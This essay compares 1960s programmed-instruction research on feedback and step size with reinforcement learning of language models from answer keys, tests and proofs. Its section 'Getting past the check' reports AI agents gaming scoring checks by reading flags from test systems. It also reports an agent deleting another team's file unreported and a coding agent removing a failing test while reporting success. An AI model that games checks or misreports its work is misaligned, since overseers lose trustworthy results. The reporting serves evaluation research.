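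It also fits Skinner's theory, though not his optimism. Immediate feedback did affect how carefully people read, but it rewarded reading enough to fill the blank. The students were being sensible, since nobody had told them which other parts mattered and the feedback after each frame would have suggested that they had missed nothing.

However, eye movements measure attention, not learning. A student may look at a sentence for a long time because it is confusing, or take in a simple one at a glance. To show that a high blackout ratio makes a programme teach less, researchers also need to test what students know afterwards.

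### An explanation for the conflicting experiments

Holland and Kemp thought the ratio might explain why composing answers had helped students in some experiments but not in others. According to Wong, they reviewed earlier comparisons of answer formats in a 1965 paper and found that the results depended on how closely the required answers related to the critical content. The following year, Kemp and Holland re-examined programmes from such experiments and argued that many contained excessive and irrelevant text, which gave students too many hints and reduced what they learned.

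If a blank depends on the whole frame, a student who fills it in has to read carefully, while a student who sees the completed sentence can skim, so composing should produce better results. If the blank depends on only three words, both students can skim, and the one who writes only spends more time. This would explain why writing so often took longer without raising scores.

Kemp and Holland were explaining results that were already known, though, and an explanation chosen after the fact can fit the results by luck. Programmes with different blackout ratios also usually differ in other ways, such as subject, length and the kind of final test. The explanation would be more convincing if they had measured the ratios first and predicted which experiments would favour composing.

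Tobias offered a rival explanation, that composing mainly helps with words the student does not yet know. The two explanations are hard to separate because students can often guess a familiar word from very little text. For example, most people can complete "heat and ----" without a physics lesson. A technical term is harder to guess, so students may have to read more of the frame to find it. Tobias found a benefit only for the technical frames in a lesson on the heart, but those frames may also have required more reading.

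But a new term is sometimes easy to supply. Skinner's programme tells students that the fine wire in a bulb is called a filament, and the next frame asks for another name for "the fine wire". Such blanks could explain why engineering students learning FORTRAN gained nothing from writing technical terms, a result that poses a problem for Tobias's view. This is only a guess without the FORTRAN programme's blackout ratio.

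Experiments with Holland's own frames provide some support. In a 1963 experiment that Wong reports, Williams taught 128 college students with 192 frames from *The Analysis of Behavior*, the programme Holland wrote with Skinner. Some students wrote their answers and some chose them from options. Others read complete sentences, with or without the key words underlined. On a test with 20 blanks to fill and two essay questions, students who had written or chosen answers averaged 23.35, while the readers averaged 20.65. Wong's experiment, which also favoured answering over plain reading, used frames from the same programme.

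Holland's explanation predicts this result if he followed his own rule when he wrote those frames. But in Williams's experiment, only the students who answered received feedback, which may account for some of the difference. The advantage was also for students who wrote answers and students who chose them from a list combined, so having to answer may have mattered more than composing the answer.

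Even this programme had frames with shortcuts, such as the one about how positive and negative reinforcement affect the rate of response. Many beginners would probably expect negative reinforcement to reduce a behaviour, so the important word is "negative". A student who read only "reinforcement ---- the rate of response" could correctly write "increase" and keep that misconception.

A direct test would use two versions of a programme like Doran and Holland's, one with a high blackout ratio and one with a low one. In each version, some students would compose answers and others would read the completed sentences. If Kemp and Holland were right, composing should help much more in the low-ratio version. All students should also take a final test on the parts of the frames they could skip, because a test on the missing words alone would, like the programme, not check whether they had learned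 the rest.

The available evidence supports a narrower claim than Skinner's. Composing an answer helps when the student can get it right only by doing what the lesson is meant to teach, such as comparing two cases, applying a definition or remembering what a number refers to. This is hard to arrange because a blank that depends on the whole frame gives students more chances to make mistakes, and Skinner wanted them to be right almost every time. An author who removes every likely mistake may also remove the need to think, and the error count will not reveal this. Rewarding a language model only for its final figure has the same weakness, since the model can get the figure right without the intended reasoning.

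## AI rewards checked by answer keys, tests and proofs

When an automatic check decides the reward, fluent or flattering writing earns no reward by itself. But most checks cover only the end product, much as Skinner's machine checked only the word in the blank. What a model learns depends on how many ways there are to pass the check and which of them it already tends to use.

### Eight attempts at one question

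A common training procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeek's work on mathematics. Once the check has given several answers to one question their rewards, usually 1 or 0, the training program compares each answer with the rest of the group by computing its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

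Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
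|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore gets the strongest push. This is useful if the model has found a good method, but a lucky guess gets the same push. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions will be right about twice in eight attempts, as in the worked example. Over many questions, the pushes from lucky guesses should mostly cancel out, because they favour no particular method. But training will reinforce a faulty method that is right more often than the alternatives.

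Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Lambert describes a variant without this division, but notes that it gives less weight to the hardest questions, where a single success may be the most informative.

GRPO also normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a mistaken step, training makes that step more probable along with the rest.

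The length of an answer can also affect what the model learns to write, regardless of whether the answer is right. Some versions of the training method average the update over each answer's tokens, so in Lambert's example each token of a four-token answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token answer gets 0.14. Each token of a long wrong answer is therefore penalised less than each token of a short wrong one.

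### What it takes to pass

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so an answer key would accept it. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, and the trick works for very few other fractions. An answer key is therefore a poor check on the reasoning behind one answer but a better check on a method, provided the questions vary enough.

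How easily a model can reach the answer by accident also matters. Many competition problems have small whole numbers as answers, and a model can arrive at 7 in many ways. Few mistaken calculations would end in 8586.00036544592, the answer to an arithmetic problem in an experiment described below.

Checking an answer against a key sometimes takes judgement, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1.5 and 3/2. Developers often use a language model to decide whether two answers match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, cites evidence that such models sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematical problems. When they do, the reward again depends partly on how the answer looks.

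Software tests run the program, which rules out code that only looks right. But they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. If the only test of a Fibonacci program is whether the tenth number is 55, a program that always prints 55 will pass. Adding tests makes this kind of shortcut harder, but a model can still write a special rule for each test if it can read them, or delete the ones it fails if it can edit them.

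A proof checker is much stricter. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language for stating theorems and writing their proofs. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. A proof with a missing step fails, even if the text around it is persuasive.

The remaining weakness is that the theorem may be misstated. Someone might want a theorem about prime numbers greater than 2 but accidentally type "even prime numbers greater than 2". No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is trivially true, and Lean will accept a short proof of a useless theorem. People still have to read the statement, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

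In early 2025, models scored impressively in competitions such as the AIME, which requires only a numerical answer to each problem. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Petrov and colleagues, tested 11 of the best models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The best model earned about a quarter of the marks, and most earned under 5 per cent. A high score for final answers therefore did not guarantee an ability to write proofs. Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the gap does not measure faulty reasoning alone.

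That result is now out of date. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100 per cent on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs.

### Rewards that ignored the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with wrong rewards can sometimes improve a model, so the gains from a verifiable reward may not always come from its being right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese mathematics model, on the same questions with five different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model had solved 49.4 per cent of them.

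| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Pure chance, with even odds | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Wrong and random rewards did little for two other model families, Llama and OLMo, or made them worse. So the explanation must lie partly in what Qwen had already learned.

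Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen. In 65 per cent of its answers, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. After training with wrong or random rewards, over 90 per cent of answers contained code. Training with correct rewards also made the model write code more often at first, but it did so less often as it got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning something more from the correct rewards.

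To test whether the habit mattered, the researchers made the model begin each answer with a sentence saying that it would use Python. This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but cut a Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Rewarding answers only for including the word "python" also improved Qwen. The reward for boxed answers no longer helped when the researchers combined it with a ban on that word. But with the reward for wrong answers, the same ban made no difference on MATH-500, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

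Rewarding wrong answers may help because many of them are close to the right one and take mostly correct reasoning to reach. Random rewards are more puzzling because they favour no answer, and since the advantages in each group add up to zero, one would expect the updates to cancel out.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit in GRPO. The training program makes several updates on each batch of answers, and the limit stops them from moving any token's probability too far from its starting value. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 5 per cent can rise only to 6 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100 without reaching the limit. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and training gradually strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer brought reliable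 gains, and scores rose or fell by chance.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in ability. A rise in score after training with verifiable rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned from the reward, unless a similar run with random rewards produces no such rise.

### Covering up part of the question

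Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked this by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. This is the closest test in this research to the blackout test for programmed instruction, because both remove words to see whether they are needed to answer.

In one example with an even shorter excerpt, the models were given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full question was how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. A Qwen model completed it word for word and correctly answered 7. A Llama model invented a different question and answered it incorrectly.

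| First 60 per cent of each question shown | Rest of the question reproduced exactly | Correct answer to the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newer questions | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B on newer questions | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training text. A frame with a high blackout ratio gives away its own answer. Here, though, the visible text often contained no clue and the model produced the answer from memory, so even a perfectly written question would not have prevented this.

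Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems with random numbers, which cannot have leaked. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that the gains from spurious rewards came from recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. On AIME problems from 2024, wrong and random rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training text, rewards not based on the right answer changed the score by anywhere from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

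The measured gain from training also depends on how the untrained model is tested. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model does much better without the standard chat format, so some of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training that supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat giving the untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training.

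But memory is probably not the full explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. Wu's problems were also bare calculations, where a habit of writing code may help less than in problems that must first be translated into mathematics. The clean test is therefore stronger evidence against a general benefit from random rewards than against the code explanation.

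Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, likewise argue that spurious rewards can help even when no questions have leaked. They found that the limit in GRPO makes a model's answers more confident and less varied under such rewards, but that greater confidence alone does not raise scores. The paper also reports that none of the training questions came from datasets listed among Qwen's sources, but this is only mildly reassuring because Wu and colleagues were concerned about the test questions.

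*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours the memory explanation and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But for these tests, the paper counted every question that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it set out to explain.

### Why guessing pays

Many students learn never to leave an exam question blank, because a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models face the same incentive. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), many of the most widely cited AI tests score answers this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last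 Exam.

The remedy is to subtract marks for errors. Suppose a model should answer only if it is more than a fraction t sure of being right. Then a wrong answer should cost t/(1−t) marks. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 marks. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, giving it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 marks on average, so the model should answer. At 60 per cent, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know".

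The same marks directly affect training in GRPO. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question about an obscure date. One is right, four are wrong, and three are "I don't know".

| Attempt | Advantage if errors cost nothing | Advantage if errors cost 3 marks |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +2.65 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.83 |
| A wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.98 |

Without the penalty, training discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know as much as it discourages it from making up an answer. The penalty encourages the model to say that it doesn't know, which seems right here because only one in five of its guesses was correct.

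The penalty could hinder learning during training, though. With a penalty of 3, the model would score higher on average by declining nearly all the medium-difficulty problems that developers prefer for training. If it learned to do so, it would stop producing the attempts it could learn from. A student practising hard problems should also try an answer before being sure of it. It may therefore make more sense to use the penalty for factual questions, or late in training, than for every problem from the start.

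### Getting past the check

Reward hacking is much easier for agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and often search the web. In many cybersecurity tests, an agent must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string called the flag. The check only compares strings, so it accepts the flag however the agent got it.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 leading models that attempted 23 such tasks, with an individual audit of all 1,518 records. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test system's files, much as a student might peek at the printed answer.

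As the instructions not to cheat became stricter, the models' rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating after being warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3 per cent of its records from the same set of tasks. NIST searched old records with an automatic tool and had people confirm what it flagged, and it acknowledges that the tool may have missed cases. NIST's figure is also a share of all records, while Kouremetis's 37.1 per cent is a share of only the successful ones. Even so, the difference suggests that the amount of cheating people find depends heavily on how carefully they look.

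The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another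 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order near the top of the table could easily change, but the difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Current training methods evidently do not always produce models that cheat often, though the figures do not show what the developers of the better models did differently. A model with a low rate on these scenarios may still cheat on tasks where cheating is harder to detect.

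Agents sometimes misreport their work in real use too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent removed a test it could not get to work. It noted the removal in its private reasoning, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. The result would have passed a check that counted only failing tests.

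Even at two per cent, someone who runs a hundred sessions a week would get about two such cases, and they are hard to spot because the agent's report looks like success. Faisal also describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

Shortcuts and leaked answers explain much of what models now produce, but not all of it. A model that only recognises plausible text should fail when the answer is unpublished and plausibility does not affect the check. Several results from autumn 2026 meet both conditions.

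The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with a list of conditions on n variables, where each condition involves three of the variables. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any method must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

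On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. One example is 2^√n, which is 1,024 for 100 variables, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits.

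In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes the announcement of a Lean proof obtained with Claude in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but leaves discussion of it to the following week.

The 3-SAT result is especially hard to explain as repetition of familiar text, because much of the existing literature assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it sounds. Lean can still accept a correct proof of a badly stated theorem, but the simpler proofs make that less of a concern here, because other people understood the result well enough to prove it in their own way. These models fully met Skinner's requirement that answers be composed rather than recognised.

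The proofs do not show which part of the training made them possible, because the models had learned from existing mathematics, from examples and from several kinds of reward. A published proof also does not show how often a model succeeds, since a system can make a great many attempts and use the checker to reject the failures. The proofs therefore do not establish that rewards for correct final answers taught the models to prove theorems, or that models are equally dependable where no such check exists.

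*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One would expect this gap if models improve most at whatever developers can check. Training may not be the only cause, because a check that supplies the reward during training can also be used afterwards to pick the one good attempt out of many bad ones. A business plan or a history essay has no such check, so developers have to rely on judges who can mistake a convincing answer for a good one.

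## What small steps and confirmation did for students

A language model in reinforcement learning usually gets one score for a whole answer. Skinner wanted his students to get a reward about every half minute. The reward was confirmation that their answer was right, and he kept the steps small so that students would be right nearly every time. In the 1960s researchers tried making the steps larger and leaving out the confirmation. Smaller steps sometimes helped, but confirmation made surprisingly little difference in programmes that students found easy.

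### Why Skinner wanted so many steps

In his 1954 Pittsburgh talk, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 12*, Skinner said that perhaps the most serious criticism of the classroom was how rarely it provided reinforcement. He estimated that a teacher could arrange only a few thousand reinforcement contingencies in the first four years of school, but thought arithmetic needed about 25,000.

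If a school year has 180 days, 25,000 contingencies over four years come to about 35 a day for each child, or more than a thousand a day for a class of 30. No teacher could keep that up. A child spending 15 minutes a day on a machine, which Skinner later thought would be enough, would have to answer a frame every 26 seconds, which is demanding but not absurd. The Harvard undergraduates took a median of fourteen and a half hours to complete about 1,400 frames, or about 37 seconds per frame.

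The steps also had to be small, because the machine could reward few answers if most students got a frame wrong. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 14* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022), Skinner wrote that animals and people can learn carefully programmed material with few or no errors.

Skinner expected teachers to object that such material was too easy. He thought they had come to rely on errors to keep students anxious enough to pay attention. They avoided calling on the student who obviously knew the answer, dropped test questions that everyone got right, and put one or two very hard problems at the end of each textbook section. He believed these habits served to motivate students and had nothing to do with how people learn. If confirmation kept students working, teachers could do without the anxiety, and he suggested that nothing would then be more effective than "giving a point away."

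Skinner also had a good answer to the claim that difficult courses teach students to think. Students who complete a difficult course are better students on average, but they may have been better to begin with, so their success doesn't show that making a course confusing helped anyone.

Skinner had less support for his claim that there was "no evidence that what is easily learned is more readily forgotten". Memory researchers have since found conditions in which extra difficulty, or even failure, improves retention. In experiments published in 2009, Kornell, Hays and Bjork had people guess the second word of loosely related pairs such as "whale" and "mammal". The guesses were nearly always wrong, but people who guessed and then saw the answer remembered it better than people who spent the same total time studying the pair.

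So an error need not do harm if the student then sees the right answer, as students did on Skinner's machine. But these experiments lasted minutes and used adult volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how months of failure affect a nine-year-old's willingness to carry on with arithmetic.

Skinner conceded that students might come to depend on the machine and cope even less well with ordinary books and lectures. He thought a good programme would "wean" them by withdrawing its help towards the end, for instance by asking about material they had studied in some other form.

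### What a lower error rate shows

After Holland revised the Harvard psychology programme, its error rate fell from 20.1 to 11.0 per cent. Over 1,400 frames, that is a drop from about 280 mistakes to about 150.

Skinner pointed out that error counts let a programme's writer find the exact frame that is causing trouble, whereas a textbook writer can rarely say which sentence on a page is at fault. Often the trouble is a step that the programme's writer left out because it seemed obvious.

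But students can make fewer mistakes for several reasons. The author may have explained something better or supplied a missing step, or may have added a hint that lets students fill the blank without following the lesson, which is the weakness that Holland's own blackout ratio measures. The two error rates don't show which of these happened. To find out whether the revised programme taught more, one would have to give each version to a similar group of students and then set both groups the same examination.

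Even a very low error rate can overstate what students know. In trials of Amato's public-speaking programme, students answered fewer than 6 per cent of the questions wrongly. Yet students who later completed the programme by writing their answers got about 18 per cent of the final test questions wrong, even though the test followed the lesson and was multiple choice.

Knapp and Desrochers's students got most of their written answers wrong during the lesson, but they saw the right answer each time and still matched the clicker group on the test. An error rate measures how hard students found the frames at the time, but how much they learn also depends on what happens after an error.

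### Fifty-four frames or one page

In some early experiments, smaller steps helped. Evans, Glaser and Homme prepared versions of one lesson that ranged from 30 to 68 frames, and students who took more and smaller steps generally did better, immediately and a week later. Coulson and Silberman's students also scored higher with small steps, but took longer.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the size of the steps, because a version with twice as many frames usually also has more words, practice and hints, and takes students longer. The dissertation *Interacting Effects of Varying Step Size and Feedback in Programed Instruction* says that what had once looked simple turned out to be "an extremely complex instance of meaningful verbal learning".

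In a 1964 article, Pressey took 54 frames from Holland and Skinner's *The Analysis of Behavior* and filled in all the blanks, which produced a repetitive text of about 1,100 words. Pressey then rewrote it as 360 words of ordinary English. Colleagues agreed that the short passage taught the same material.

Maltby (1964), in *The Mathematics Teacher Shortage, Class Size and Programmed Learning*, reports results for psychology and education students. In each subject, one group worked through the frames and a second read the passage. A third read the passage and answered seven questions that showed them when they had marked the right answer. A fourth took the test without instruction. The groups averaged 31 students.

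| What students studied | Average score, psychology students | Average score, education students |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| The 54 frames | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| The 360-word passage | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| The passage and seven questions | 9.3 | 12.4 |

The education students learned as much from the passage as from the frames, in about a fifteenth of the time, but the psychology students learned less from the passage alone. With seven questions added to the passage, both groups did better than the students who had filled in all the blanks.

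Pressey was hardly neutral, and the experiment covered only eight pages of a long programme. If the test asked only about points kept in the short version, it also favoured that version. Still, seven well-chosen questions with feedback did at least as much good as dozens of easy ones, which is awkward for the view that learning is built up from many small rewarded responses. Pressey concluded that meaningful learning happens by gradually clarifying and connecting ideas, not by accumulating reinforced responses.

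The evidence does not favour Crowder's alternative either. Maltby describes an experiment in which Roe tested three versions of a 93-item statistics programme on about ninety students. Students took equally long and learned equally well with a fixed sequence and with one that let them branch forward. They took longer and learned less with the version that sent them back.

### Taking the confirmation away

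Psychologists had good reason to expect that confirmation would help. Knowledge of results, or feedback only on whether an answer was right or wrong, had consistently helped people learn physical skills. For example, a blindfolded person repeatedly trying to draw a three-inch line can't improve without finding out how each attempt turned out.

A student who has just completed "heat and ----" with "light" is already fairly sure of the answer, so the machine only confirms it.

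Moore and Smith left knowledge of results out of a spelling programme in 1961 and ran another experiment on the question in 1964. Knowledge of results made no reliable difference to what students learned in either experiment.

Krumboltz and Weisman (1962) varied how often students saw the right answer, from after every frame to never. The cases in between were worth testing because animals fed for only some of their responses often keep responding longer after the food stops than animals fed for every response. If confirmation works like food, confirming only some answers might do as well as confirming all of them, but confirming none should do badly. Students who never saw the answers made more errors as they worked but scored about the same as the others on the final test.

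The extra errors make sense because later frames reuse terms from earlier ones, and a student who misses a term will probably miss it again. It is more surprising that the students had caught up by the end. Perhaps the frames repeated the terms often enough to correct most mistakes anyway.

Some of these disappointing results may have occurred because students copied the printed answers. Anderson, Kulhavy and Andre found in 1971 that students learn less when they can look ahead at the answers. In their follow-up study, *Conditions under which feedback facilitates learning from programmed lessons* (1972), 119 college students worked through an introduction to population genetics. Students who saw the answers after responding did significantly better on the final test than those who saw them before.

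This shows that the order matters, but not why, because Skinner could have predicted the result as easily as his critics. A student who already has the answer has no reason to think about the question, which would explain the result if feedback is information. If feedback is a reward, the student earns it by copying, so it strengthens copying.

Tudor and Bostow's comparison of typing with and without correction does not settle this either. The groups were small, and the typists who did best received both correction and confirmation, so either could have helped them.

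### Correction or reward

Raymond Kulhavy argued in 1977 that feedback helps students mainly by correcting their errors. This would explain why it had so little effect in Skinner's kind of programme. If students get 5 per cent of 1,400 frames wrong, feedback corrects 70 answers and confirms 1,330. If confirmation were a powerful reward, taking away 1,330 rewards ought to lower test scores. But if feedback mainly corrects errors, removing it deprives students of only 70 corrections, and later frames may supply some of those.

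By the same reasoning, an easy programme is badly suited to comparing different kinds of correction. Gilman (1968) made this point in *A Comparison of Several Feedback Methods for Correcting Errors by Computer-Assisted Instruction*, and chose 30 commonly misunderstood ideas from general science so that the 75 university students would already have misconceptions to correct. One group got no feedback, another saw "correct" or "wrong", a third saw the correct response, and two more received other kinds of feedback.

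Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, cites the published version of Gilman's experiment among the evidence that feedback tailored to a student's response works better than just marking the answer right or wrong or telling the student to keep trying. In another computer lesson, on statistics, students who saw the correct answer learned the most, those who saw only whether they were right learned less, and those who got no feedback learned the least. The benefit seemed to come from correcting errors.

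The most direct test of whether feedback works as a reward is to compare its effects after right and wrong answers. Pashler, Cepeda, Wixted and Rohrer did this in 2005 with pairs of foreign and English words. Showing the correct word after a wrong answer increased what people remembered a week later nearly sixfold, while showing it after a right answer made little difference. If the feedback had worked mainly as a reward, it should have helped more after right answers.

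Butler, Karpicke and Roediger found in 2008 that feedback also improved memory for right answers when people had not been sure of them. Someone who half guesses "Neptune" and then finds out that it is right has learned something, although there was no error to correct. *Feedback in Written Instruction* (Kulhavy and Stock, 1989) also treats the student's confidence as central. It describes feedback as information and discusses whether feedback counts as a reinforcer at all. Smith and Kimball (2010) think feedback probably both strengthens right answers and corrects wrong ones, but that nobody understands very well which matters more in a given situation.

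Delay is another problem for the reward account. Reinforcement normally works best immediately after the behaviour, which is why Skinner wanted a machine. Yet in several experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, students who waited a day or two to see the answers to a test remembered more a week later than students who saw them at once. They may have forgotten their wrong answers by then, or the wait may have given them a second study session at a useful interval. In programmed instruction, delayed answers have done no better than immediate ones. Making students pause between the feedback and the next frame looks more promising.

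In 1991 Bangert-Drowns et al. combined 58 effect sizes from 40 reports on feedback. They found that its effect depended on the type of feedback, the type of instruction, and whether students could look up answers in advance. Under the best conditions the effect could be quite large. They concluded that feedback corrects errors when students have to retrieve or apply specific knowledge and then pay attention to the response.

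For programmed instruction in particular, right-or-wrong feedback has the weakest evidence behind it. Showing the correct answer has helped in several experiments, and explaining it has helped more, though explanations take longer to write and read. A verifiable reward for a language model also usually amounts to "right" or "wrong", but the comparison is loose, because training turns the reward directly into changes in the model's weights, while a student who sees "wrong" has to work out what to change.

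More feedback isn't always better for students. Shute notes that about a third of the studies in two major meta-analyses found that feedback harmed learning. This can happen when feedback seems critical or controlling, ranks students against each other, or interrupts them while they're solving a problem. Very long feedback may go unread. Schimmel's 1983 analysis of 15 experiments found no significant relation between the amount of information in feedback and its effect, but found larger effects in computer lessons than in programmed instruction.

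Students may also remember a correction without being able to use it elsewhere. Phye and Sanders gave students either general advice or the correct answers while they solved verbal analogies. Those who had seen the answers did clearly better on a later retention test, but not on new problems.

### The behaviourist reply

A behaviourist can answer much of this by definition: a consequence counts as reinforcement only if it makes the behaviour it follows more likely. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon but not for a full one. If seeing "light" printed in the corner did not improve a student's later answers, it was not a reinforcer for that student, and the experiment did not test reinforcement.

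This is a fair point, but it makes Skinner's advice harder to apply, because a teacher would first have to find out what reinforces each student. It also fits poorly with his design, in which the right answer was the reinforcer for everyone. If a failed experiment shows only that the reward was not a reward, it is hard to see what result could have counted against him.

A better reply is that students without confirmation still got rewards, because they could usually tell that they had filled the blank correctly, and finishing one frame brought them the next. On this view, the experimenters removed only a small extra reward, so confirmation would have little effect in an easy programme. The correction account makes the same prediction, so the early experiments alone don't show which account is right. Pashler and colleagues' results with word pairs are harder to explain by reward, because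 feedback helped a lot after wrong answers but very little after right ones.

Skinner also wanted feedback to keep students working or, in lay terms, to hold their interest. An experiment that makes every student finish the programme and then compares test scores would not measure this effect. At Harvard, most students worked for an hour or more with little effort, though they often felt tired afterwards. Skinner thought they were, if anything, too eager, and planned to change the contingencies to reduce their motivation. He did not compare them with students who got no confirmation, so the novelty of the machines could equally explain why they kept working.

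The students also had a practical reason to keep going, because the 48 disks covered the facts in about 200 pages of the course textbook, which they were still expected to know.

### Algebra in Roanoke

The most famous school trial took place in Roanoke, Virginia, in 1960. Time reported that 34 eighth-graders finished a year of algebra in six months, working 50 minutes a day without homework, and that 41 per cent of them tested at ninth-grade level or better. Twenty-five of the students retook a test the following year and averaged at least 90 per cent of their first scores. Allen Calvin, the psychologist who ran the trial, called the results "truly striking".

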